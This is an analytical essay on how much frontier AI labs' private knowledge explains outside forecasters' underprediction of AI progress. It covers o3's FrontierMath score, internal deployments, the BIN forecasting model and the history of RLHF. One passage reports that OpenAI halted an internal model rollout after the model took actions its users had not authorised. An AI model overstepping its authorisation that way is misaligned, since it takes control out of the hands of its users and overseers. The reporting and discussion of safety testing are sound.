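# What frontier AI labs knew in advance, and how much of outside forecasters' underprediction it explains

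## What frontier labs know before they publish

AI forecasters put numbers and dates on AI progress. For example, they predict the best score on a mathematics test at the end of next year, or the month in which a company will release its next model. Most of them work outside the frontier labs, the companies that build the strongest systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs keep many of their models, results and plans private. Outside forecasters, who can't see this material, have repeatedly underpredicted progress, expecting less than occurred or expecting it later.

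In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best public score was 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, had been asking people to forecast the best score at the end of 2025. They lowered o3's score to 24% to allow for its cost, but it still exceeded the median forecast from before the announcement, a year ahead of the forecast date.

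Somebody at OpenAI knew o3's score before 20 December, but the people answering the survey did not. However, OpenAI had released an early version of o1, o3's predecessor, in September, and the survey's briefing included a remark that this version would probably do much better on FrontierMath with more trials. The forecasters may therefore have underpredicted because they lacked information or because they misjudged what they had.

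### How companies build a model

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models with each other and from year to year. Developers build models in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes in plain terms.

In pretraining, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a general-purpose "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model to a particular purpose, using less computing power and a lot of human labour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise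 bad ones. When the rewards are based on people's preferences between answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rewards can also be based on correctness, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or a program runs.

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of steps before answering. It uses more computing power on each question, and letting it run longer often improves its answers. For most of the past decade, models improved mainly because developers made training runs larger, so a forecaster who extrapolated only from their size would have missed this other source of progress.

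Scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes, retry and run for many steps, can change a score a good deal. RE-Bench is a benchmark of seven AI research tasks on which an engineer's reference solution scores 1.0. The top result at the end of 2024 was 0.61, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a very simple scaffold that gave it 128 separate half-hour attempts at each task and kept the best. That score depended on the scaffold and the number of attempts as well as the model.

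### From idea to release

Most ideas at OpenAI begin as small experiments, and researchers put the promising ones into a bigger run, according to Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in June 2025 after just over a year there. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) excerpted French-Owen's memoir of the company on his blog.

At first only a few people know of an idea, and they do not know whether it will work. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* recounts that when French-Owen asked about the roadmap for the next quarter, colleagues at OpenAI told him there was none. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* includes his remark that it was often unclear beforehand which ideas would succeed.

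At this stage, outsiders can draw on published papers and job moves. In January 2026 Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left to work on continuous learning, in which models keep learning from new data without losing what they knew. People close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leadership had turned down his requests for more computing power and staff, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). An outsider could infer from that one departure that a leading researcher thought continuous learning was promising and that OpenAI was not devoting many resources to it.

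Small experiments give the first evidence that a method works, though colleagues may not accept it. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, one of the three core team members, said the ideas dated from about six months earlier. Noam Brown, another member, recalled a fair amount of scepticism inside the company when Wei pitched the technique, which eased as the model improved on tasks where no simple check can confirm an answer.

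Outsiders see nothing of this kind unless another lab makes the same discovery and publishes it. For example, Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. Buck and Anders think they would have helped outsiders predict AI progress.

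A large training run involves many more staff, who learn about the model during training as developers save and test "snapshots" of it. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that early signs during training had suggested very strong general abilities. Companies have reason to keep quiet about a run in progress, because news of it would tip off competitors. Outsiders depend on leaks, which can be informative. French-Owen regularly read news about OpenAI in the press that the company had not yet announced to its own staff.

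Employees then begin to use the model. Anthropic ran its first 24-hour review of how safely a model behaved on Mythos Preview, and opened an early version to internal use on 24 February 2026. The public saw test results in April. In the weeks between, Anthropic's staff knew things about the model that no benchmark captures, such as how much faster they worked with it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites their average estimate, a fourfold gain. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic staff also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before release, and OpenAI staff GPT-5.5.

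Outsiders see least at this stage. Companies describe a model's abilities when they release it or shortly afterwards, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether they assess in-house models the same way. California's SB 53 now requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a developer has used a model. Neither text specifies what a company must reveal about its internal models or make public, as Charnock and colleagues point out, and forecasters learn little from a summary that goes only to a regulator.

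Safety testing overlaps with internal use. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model keeps to what its users and developers have authorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among several new precautions. Testing before internal use does not catch everything. In August 2026 IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had halted a limited internal rollout of another model after it took actions that users had not authorised, then added new tests and brought the model back on a restricted basis. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few external testers, including government organisations, who therefore knew its abilities before the public did. OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4.

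Labs now limit access to some new models. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale and gave it only to partners that maintain important software. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought a company would hold back its large model and use it to train the cheaper ones it sells. In that case, the public would be judging progress by the cheaper models.

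### Four things an insider may know

An insider may know that a method works, that a model exists, what it scores, or when the company will release it. Companies often disclose these facts separately. On 20 December 2024 outsiders learned that o3 existed and what it scored, but OpenAI had not explained how it worked or set a release date for customers, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) noted. In July 2025, in a post reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei gave the Olympiad model's score and said OpenAI would release nothing with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The team withheld the details of the method.

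Which facts help a forecaster most depends on the question. The release date matters most for predicting which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of the month. Knowing that a new training method works, even if no finished model uses it yet, is more useful for predicting mathematics scores two years ahead.

Scores need the most care because insiders also know the test conditions. When Epoch AI tested the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10% on FrontierMath, still well above the old 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* explained that the December version was a prerelease and that the set of problems had changed in between. OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software repairs, came from the best of five attempts, and Binksmith and colleagues declined to count it.

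Outsiders also did not know that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this under their agreement. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. A forecaster who had known about the funding in November might have guessed that OpenAI had a model it wanted to try on hard mathematics, though the evidence for that guess would have been weak.

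### Walls between companies and inside them

Employees of an AI lab know at most their own company's secrets. Apart from gossip, they learn about other labs' work when it is announced, like everyone else. According to Buck and Anders, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most people had expected, including staff at American AI companies. Labs can also be wrong about what their rivals know. In the same essay, Buck and Anders relay a report that when OpenAI was being secretive about using reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, it wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew of the technique.

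Companies also restrict what their own staff can know. While OpenAI was developing o1 under the codename Strawberry, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which draws on the same reporting, describes stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. French-Owen found similar restrictions in the company's chat system, where permissions determined who could read what.

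An "insider" may be a chief executive, a researcher with clearance for one project, or an engineer who learns of a launch from the news. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee's access closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. For someone working on AI safety, they think this access is worth about two and a half months of foresight. Both figures are rough personal estimates, and an ordinary forecaster would know less than their outside researcher, who hears a good deal from friends in the companies.

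### Three causes of a missed forecast

A forecast may turn out too low because the forecaster lacked a decisive fact that a company knew but had not published. o3's FrontierMath score was such a fact in the days before OpenAI announced it.

Forecasters also underpredict when they miss or discount a decisive fact that has already been published. The survey that recorded the FrontierMath miss provides a small example. It also asked about Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests, and told respondents that the best score so far was 35%. A US government institute had tested o1 and found 45%, but the survey team did not know this while the survey was running. Respondents who relied on the briefing therefore started ten points too low for reasons unrelated to company secrecy.

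The remaining cause is an unforeseen development, meaning a decisive fact that nobody inside or outside the labs knew yet. ChatGPT's reception in 2022 seems to have been one, since it surprised even the people who built the product.

Why a forecaster underpredicted depends on when they made the forecast. Anyone who in mid-2024 called an Olympiad gold medal in 2025 unlikely was wrong because of an unforeseen development, since Wei's ideas had not yet come together. An outsider who said the same in June 2025 lacked secret knowledge, because by then the team had strong evidence that its technique worked. But that knowledge was less of an advantage than it might seem. About two months before the contest, Brown wanted to bet on gold, and a fellow OpenAI researcher, who had far more evidence than any outsider, put the chance below one in three. After the result, Brown wrote in a post quoted by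 Willison (2025) that people at a frontier lab usually know where capabilities stand months before anyone else, but that this result had surprised many researchers at OpenAI.

The disclosure lag is the time between a method or model working inside a company and the public learning of it. It limits how much of outside forecasters' error secrecy can explain. If a method worked inside a company for six months before outsiders heard of it, secrecy can account for errors in forecasts made during those six months, but not in forecasts made two years earlier.

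## How to tell missing information from bad judgement

A single wrong forecast, such as the one for o3's FrontierMath score, looks the same whether the forecaster lacked a fact or misread the facts available. But over many forecasts, missing information and bad judgement produce different patterns of error.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model, the BIN model, that traces a forecaster's errors to bias, noise and a shortage of information. Bias is error in one direction, such as a habit of giving probabilities that are too low. Noise is random error, which raises some forecasts and lowers others for reasons unrelated to what will happen. Information is the relevant evidence that the forecaster uses.

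### Two tosses of a coin

Satopää and colleagues start with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability that both tosses come up heads. Over many rounds, this happens a quarter of the time.

Suppose two forecasters know a coin is fair, and in each round they estimate the chance that two tosses will both land heads. One sees neither toss and says 25% every round. The other sees the first toss and says 0% if it is tails and 50% if it is heads. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the second forecaster's average is also 25%. Seeing the first toss spreads the forecasts out and makes them more accurate, but it does not change their average.

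Unlike missing information, bias changes the average forecast. A forecaster who wrongly believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time gives two heads in a row a 36% chance before any toss, because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36. After seeing the first toss, this forecaster says 60% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails, which averages 30%. Both figures are above the true chance of 25%.

To add noise, the researcher shows a forecaster two results, one from the game and one from an unrelated toss, and the forecaster believes both are from the game. The forecaster says 100% when both results are heads and 0% otherwise. The average forecast is still 25%, but the forecasts vary more than the evidence justifies. Their variance, which measures how widely they spread, is 0.1875. Of that, 0.0625 is information, because it moves together with the real outcome, and the other 0.125 is noise.

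### The model

We can't inspect a war, an election or an AI release as we can a coin, so the model uses a hidden variable, Z∗, which adds up all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that nobody has yet. The event happens if Z∗ is above 0. Z∗ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ∗ and variance 1. The base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen, equals Φ(μ∗), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below x. A base rate of 50% corresponds to a μ∗ of 0, and a base rate of 40% to about −0.25.

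The forecaster has an imperfect reading of the evidence, Z₀, which also follows a normal distribution. Three quantities describe how it relates to Z∗:

- Bias, μ₀ = E[Z₀] − E[Z∗], is the difference between the average reading and the average truth.
- Information, γ₀ = Cov(Z₀, Z∗), is the extent to which the reading and the truth move together. It runs from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing about the particular case to 1 for one who knows everything.
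- Noise, δ₀ = Var(Z₀) − γ₀, is whatever variation in the reading remains.

The forecaster then reports the probability Φ(Z₀/√(1 − γ₀)). As γ₀ approaches 1, the divisor shrinks and the forecasts move toward 0% or 100%, as they should for someone who knows nearly everything.

This formula assumes that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for both, and their forecasts would look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with less information. Nobody could then estimate bias, noise and information separately.

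### What made forecasters better

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people answered hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The researchers arranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and focused on forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

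The organisers randomly gave some forecasters training in probabilistic reasoning and put some in teams. Each year they also named the top 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year. Training improved individuals' Brier scores from 0.21 to 0.19. Its designers meant it to reduce bias, but almost all the gain came from lower noise. Working in teams improved trained forecasters' scores from 0.19 to 0.14. It reduced noise, added information, and was the only treatment that clearly reduced bias.

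Superforecasters scored 0.08 and untrained individuals scored 0.19 on the same questions. By the model's estimate, about half of that gap came from superforecasters' lower noise, a third from their lower bias and a sixth from their having more information.

The BIN model's estimate of information, γ₀, was 0.60 for superforecasters and 0.32 for untrained individuals, although both groups worked from public sources. So γ₀ measures the evidence people use, which may be much less than the evidence they could have found. The model cannot distinguish forecasters who lacked secret information from forecasters who overlooked public information without a comparison group that had the secret.

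The tournament offers one such comparison. According to Satopää's slides on the model, also titled *Bias, Information, Noise*, superforecasters were 30% ahead of intelligence analysts who forecast the same questions in prediction markets with access to classified information. The slides give no further detail, so the figure supports little more than the possibility that good judgement can outweigh access to secrets.

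Two features of the tournament limit what we can learn from it about AI forecasting. Nearly all the groups overestimated the probability of change, whereas AI forecasters have tended to expect too little change. The researchers also looked at most 60 days ahead, while many AI forecasts cover a year or more. Teams reduced bias most at the longer horizons and added the most information when questions were close to resolution, so the mix of errors a year ahead could be quite different.

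### Why missing information does not lower the average forecast

In the coin game, seeing the first toss left the average forecast at 25%. In the full model, too, extra information leaves the average forecast unchanged. Satopää and colleagues did not publish a formula for this average, so the derivation below adds to their paper, using a step from their appendix.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable ε is less than x. The forecast Φ(Z₀/√(1 − γ₀)) is therefore the probability that ε is less than Z₀/√(1 − γ₀), or equivalently that W = Z₀ − √(1 − γ₀) × ε is greater than 0. The average forecast is the probability that W is greater than 0 when Z₀ also varies across all questions.

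W follows a normal distribution, so its mean and variance settle the answer. Its mean is the mean of Z₀, which is μ∗ + μ₀. Its variance is the variance of Z₀, which is γ₀ + δ₀, plus the variance of the ε term, which is 1 − γ₀. The two γ₀ terms cancel and leave 1 + δ₀. Hence:

average forecast = Φ((μ∗ + μ₀)/√(1 + δ₀))

The formula has no term for information. If 40% of events of some kind happen, forecasters without bias or noise give them an average of 40%, whether they know almost nothing or almost everything. A forecaster with a bias of −0.75 gives them an average of about 16%, because Φ(−0.25 − 0.75) = Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16.

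Noise pulls the average forecast towards 50%. Untrained individuals in the tournament had a noise level of about 1. At that level, the average forecast rises to 43% when the base rate is 40% and falls to 72% when the base rate is 80%. Noise alone can therefore produce underprediction if most of the advances being forecast happen.

In the tournament estimates, untrained individuals had a bias of 0.36 and a noise level of 1.02, so the formula gives them an average forecast of 37% for changes that happened about 20% of the time. Superforecasters had a slight negative bias and much less noise, and the formula gives them an average of 21%.

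Survey medians and averages contain less noise than individual forecasts. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a later paper by the same researchers, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so it does little about a bias that most of the crowd shares. If a large survey of AI forecasters underpredicts across many varied questions, bias is a better explanation than noise, and ordinary missing information does not explain it.

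### Why lists of surprises mislead

That conclusion holds only when the average covers every question, including those on which nothing happened. Much writing about AI forecasts instead starts with a list of breakthroughs and asks what probability people had given them.

In the rounds of the coin game that end in two heads, the forecaster who saw no tosses gave two heads a 25% chance, and the one who saw the first toss gave it 50%. Someone who saw both tosses would have said 100%. All three were unbiased, but anyone who looked only at these rounds would think the first forecaster was far too cautious.

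In the BIN model, the average forecast among events that happened is the probability that W and Z∗ are both above 0, divided by the probability that Z∗ is above 0. The table gives the size of the effect, calculated with this formula for a base rate of 40% and no noise.

| Forecaster | All questions | Events that happened | Events that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed (γ₀ = 0.8), no bias | 40% | 75% | 17% |
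| Poorly informed (γ₀ = 0.2), no bias | 40% | 48% | 35% |
| Poorly informed (γ₀ = 0.2), bias of −0.75 | 16% | 21% | 13% |

Suppose the well-informed forecaster works at a lab and the poorly informed one does not. The outsider's probabilities were 27 points lower than the insider's for events that happened and 18 points higher for events that did not (last column). A reader who saw only the events that happened might conclude that outsiders underrate AI. The biased forecaster's probabilities were low in every column.

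Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed how badly this selection can distort a comparison of forecasters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. An ideal forecaster knew the predictable part exactly, which is the best anyone could do. An "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Over all the outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. When Lerch and colleagues scored only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against the ideal forecaster's 2.12. A forecaster who knew nothing about individual cases had the highest error on those outcomes, 4.30, despite being perfectly calibrated.

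A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking calibration avoids the trap of grouping questions by outcome, because it groups them by forecast instead. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with a supermarket whose sales forecasts are correct by construction. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast that was too high, since nobody predicts negative sales, and the best sellers tended to have forecasts that were too low. This bias disappears when items are grouped by forecast, so items forecast to sell ten a day sell ten on average.

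We can check outsiders' AI forecasts by collecting all the developments they gave about a 20% chance and counting how many occurred. If a fifth did, the outsiders were calibrated, even if a list of only the ones that occurred makes them look bad. Bias, noise and missing information also look different on a calibration plot, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happened. Bias shifts the points up or down, noise tilts the line, and missing information leaves the points on the diagonal but bunches them around the base rate.

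Some AI forecasts have been too high. In the 2025 survey whose Cybench forecast was too low, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

### When errors share a cause

Even a complete record can mislead if its questions are not independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a median year-end forecast for each of ten benchmarks. A well-calibrated median has an even chance of being too low. If the results were independent, the chance of all ten exceeding such medians would be 1 in 1,024, so a forecaster who was too low on all ten would almost certainly be biased.

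Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab has found a new training method, and that the method, if it exists, lifts all ten scores above the medians. The medians are still correct if each score has a 37.5% chance of exceeding its median without the method, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. A good forecaster should then miss all ten in the same direction about 20% of the time, because a single piece of bad luck can cause all ten misses.

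AI benchmarks resemble this case closely enough for the calculation to matter. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and reports a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. Benchmarks from different subject areas agree almost as well as those from the same area. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes most of the variation in benchmark scores to a single dimension of general capability. Errors in forecasting the scores could be less correlated than the scores themselves, but a method that raised general capability would raise most of the scores together.

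Errors can also share a cause across people. If 400 survey respondents all lacked the same secret information, their agreement is not additional evidence of bad judgement. Economists faced this problem when studying professional inflation forecasters. Most early studies concluded that the forecasters were irrational. *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts* (Keane and Runkle, 1990) did not, partly because its test allowed the forecasters' errors to be correlated.

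A crowd's average forecast may also stay too low for some time even if each member reasons well. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found that when professional forecasters raised their inflation forecasts, inflation tended to turn out even higher. According to *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, they attributed this to limited information. If each forecaster sees only part of the news and sensibly adjusts a little, the average moves less than it would if everyone had seen all of it. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) also found that the consensus reacts too little to news, but that individuals typically overreact to their own news, so their findings don't rule out bad judgement. In AI, a stretch of faster progress would leave the consensus too low for a while even if nobody was biased.

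Shared causes are a weaker excuse for underprediction when surprises keep coming. If hidden methods have a 20% chance of turning up in any one period, and periods are independent, the chance of their turning up three periods in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A forecaster who assigned 20% each time was probably assigning too little.

As before, this figure is correct only for three periods chosen in advance. If someone looks back over ten periods and picks out the surprising ones, the chance of finding at least three is about 32%, because the forecaster had ten chances to be surprised. Anyone who counts RLHF, reasoning models and scaffolding as evidence against outside forecasters therefore has to say how many periods had no hidden method.

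### Should forecasters allow for unpublished work?

The average-forecast formula assumes that the evidence forecasters lack is as likely to raise a well-judged forecast as to lower it. Labs' secrets may not fit this assumption, because a company that keeps a better AI model to itself is hiding progress. Outsiders who take the published record at face value may therefore repeatedly forecast too low. In the forecasting model this counts as bias, a negative μ₀, even though secrecy caused it.

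One response is that outsiders should have corrected for the information they lacked. Everyone who follows the field knows that labs hold unpublished work, just as investors know that companies have unannounced news. A good forecaster could raise their forecasts to allow for this, so failing to do so is a mistake of judgement.

Extrapolating a trend corrects for some missing information automatically. Suppose that labs always release a model six months after it first works. The published scores on any date then show what labs could do six months earlier, but a trend drawn through those scores and extended by a year still predicts next year's published score. A constant disclosure lag therefore matters to somebody estimating what labs can do today, but not to somebody forecasting a public benchmark from its own history. A long trend also includes the effects of earlier secrets that have since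 come out, but it cannot include the effect of a new method that a lab has already tried and that will bend the trend upwards.

The objection to expecting forecasters to allow for unpublished information is that outsiders can't guess how much it would bend the trend, or even in which direction. The delays Buck and Anders report support this. They say OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months, whereas the lag for Mythos Preview's test results was about a month. They think competition now pushes companies to release models quickly, but expect the lag to grow again if one company pulls ahead. An outsider who assumed a lag of most of a year, based on GPT-4 and o1, would have overestimated it for Mythos Preview.

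Labs' private information can also point to slower progress. Buck and Anders believe that OpenAI staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in ability. An outsider who raised their forecast to allow for hidden progress would have been less accurate on that point.

Forecasters who try to predict what labs will do can also get the direction wrong. Many respondents to the 2025 survey thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because strong hacking ability would invite scrutiny. The median forecast was 62%, and the best score was 82%. Epoch AI gives this expectation as one of two likely reasons for the underprediction, the other being that respondents did not extrapolate existing trends.

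In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, made a forecast that allowed for faster AI progress, but not by enough. Cotra predicted the longest software task that an AI model could complete half the time at the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra's median was 24 because recent progress might have been faster. In February the evaluation organisation METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The estimate was very imprecise, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that 24 hours was no longer very plausible and guessed more than 100.

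Part of that miss was probably due to private information, since Anthropic staff appear to have used Opus 4.6 before its release. But the signs of a faster trend were public, and Cotra had seen them and given them modest weight.

The objection succeeds against anyone who expects outsiders to have guessed a particular method or its date, but it is weaker against the expectation that they allow for unknown methods in general. A forecaster who cannot name the next hidden method can still estimate how often such methods have appeared, and put that much probability on a result well above trend. This barely moves the median but raises the upper end of the forecast. If results exceed a forecaster's 90% point in far more than a tenth of independent periods, the forecaster has left too little room for surprises, whether or not secret methods caused them.

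A forecaster's allowance for hidden methods should also grow as surprises accumulate. A forecaster might start with even odds that hidden methods appear in 20% of periods or in 60%. Two surprising periods in a row are nine times as likely under the higher rate (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) as under the lower (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The forecaster should now put 90% on the higher rate and give the next period a 56% chance of a surprise. Someone who still said 20% could not blame the labs' secrecy, because the two earlier surprises were public by then.

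### How many forecasts it takes

Satopää and colleagues warn that separating bias from noise in forecasts of a single event is difficult and "arguably impossible". Their example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast that Hillary Clinton had a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. Clinton lost, but a candidate with a 70% chance loses three times in ten, so nobody can know whether Silver's forecast was biased, noisy or exactly right. One event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, and the same is true of any single AI surprise.

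Separating missing information from bad judgement takes many questions. When Satopää and colleagues tested the model on simulated forecasters whose bias and noise they had set, its estimates were imprecise with 10 questions and approached the true values as the number rose to 200. Their tournament comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the model to AI forecasting systems, using 965 questions. They found that systems with similar overall accuracy had different mixtures of bias, information and noise.

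By comparison, the 2025 survey had five benchmark questions, and they were less independent than the tournament's, which ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice. Forecasts on different tournament questions had an average correlation of only 0.12. Satopää and colleagues found that their estimates held up under mild to moderate dependence, but cautioned that events driven by one underlying process, as in macroeconomics, would need their own version of the model. Benchmarks that all rise with general capability seem to fit that description.

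A handful of AI benchmarks is therefore too few for the BIN model to estimate how much of the underprediction came from secrecy. A more modest approach needs fewer questions and compares the same people's forecasts on the same question before and after a company announces a result it had been holding back. The change shows how much the missing fact affected their forecasts, and any remaining error has some other cause.

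## RLHF and GPT-4: what was public and what was held back, 2017 to 2023

Researchers published RLHF piece by piece for more than five years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so forecasters who failed to see what it would do had mostly overlooked published work. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but showed it only to a limited circle until 14 March 2023. Forecasters who failed to foresee its exam results in late 2022 had no way to try the model.

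### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it could answer a request by writing more requests like it.

The researchers began by hiring 40 contractors to write good answers to requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The training used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the contractors.

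They then trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will like. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The reward model learned from these rankings to give any answer a score, r. OpenAI's researchers had used the same device in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where the difference between two scores corresponds to the odds that a person prefers one summary to the other:

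P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is about 73%.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the model towards higher-scoring answers. Nobody had to read these answers, so a fairly small number of human judgements could guide a lot of training.

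### What appeared, and when

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had already combined a reward model with reinforcement learning, though for Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. People compared pairs of short clips of the software in action and chose the better one. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the software did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach it a complicated new behaviour.

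In 2019 OpenAI researchers applied RLHF to language models that continued text in a given style or summarised it. By September 2020 they had published the comparisons, the reward model and the PPO step for summaries of Reddit posts. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, published a paper that December proposing general-purpose language assistants as a test bed for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In April 2022 Anthropic described how it trained its own assistant with RLHF.

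OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022, between Anthropic's two papers. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement, called RLHF "an existing technique" and gave the three steps. The full paper followed in March. Fortune (2022) covered the announcement the same day and reported that OpenAI would make InstructGPT the default for all its customers. A forecaster who read the business press could therefore have known about RLHF ten months before ChatGPT.

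### On sale for a year before the paper

OpenAI's customers had been using instruction-following models since before the InstructGPT paper. According to OpenAI's announcement, an earlier version of InstructGPT dated to January 2021, and the models had been in beta for more than a year on the company's API, which developers use to access its models. January 2021 was a full year before the paper and 22 months before ChatGPT.

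However, Ouyang and colleagues mention in a footnote that OpenAI had trained these early versions only on demonstrations, the first of the three steps, so they were not RLHF models. Even the models that became the default in January 2022 used what OpenAI called a "similar but slightly different training method". According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, the 2022 model davinci-002 had learned from human demonstrations and from model answers that people rated highly, while its successor davinci-003 went through the whole process, including PPO. Customers may therefore not have had a model trained with all three steps until OpenAI released davinci-003 in late November 2022, a few days before ChatGPT.

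OpenAI published the method but was vague about which products used it. It also had private evidence of how well the method worked before January 2022, though its announcement that month does not say for how long. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

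Even after OpenAI published its RLHF results for GPT-3, forecasters had an understandable reason to discount them. Most forecasters watched benchmarks, and RLHF made the model slightly worse on several academic ones. OpenAI called this the "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in. People rated the RLHF model's responses to ordinary requests more highly, but few forecasting questions asked about such ratings. OpenAI also described RLHF as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% as much computing power and data as pretraining.

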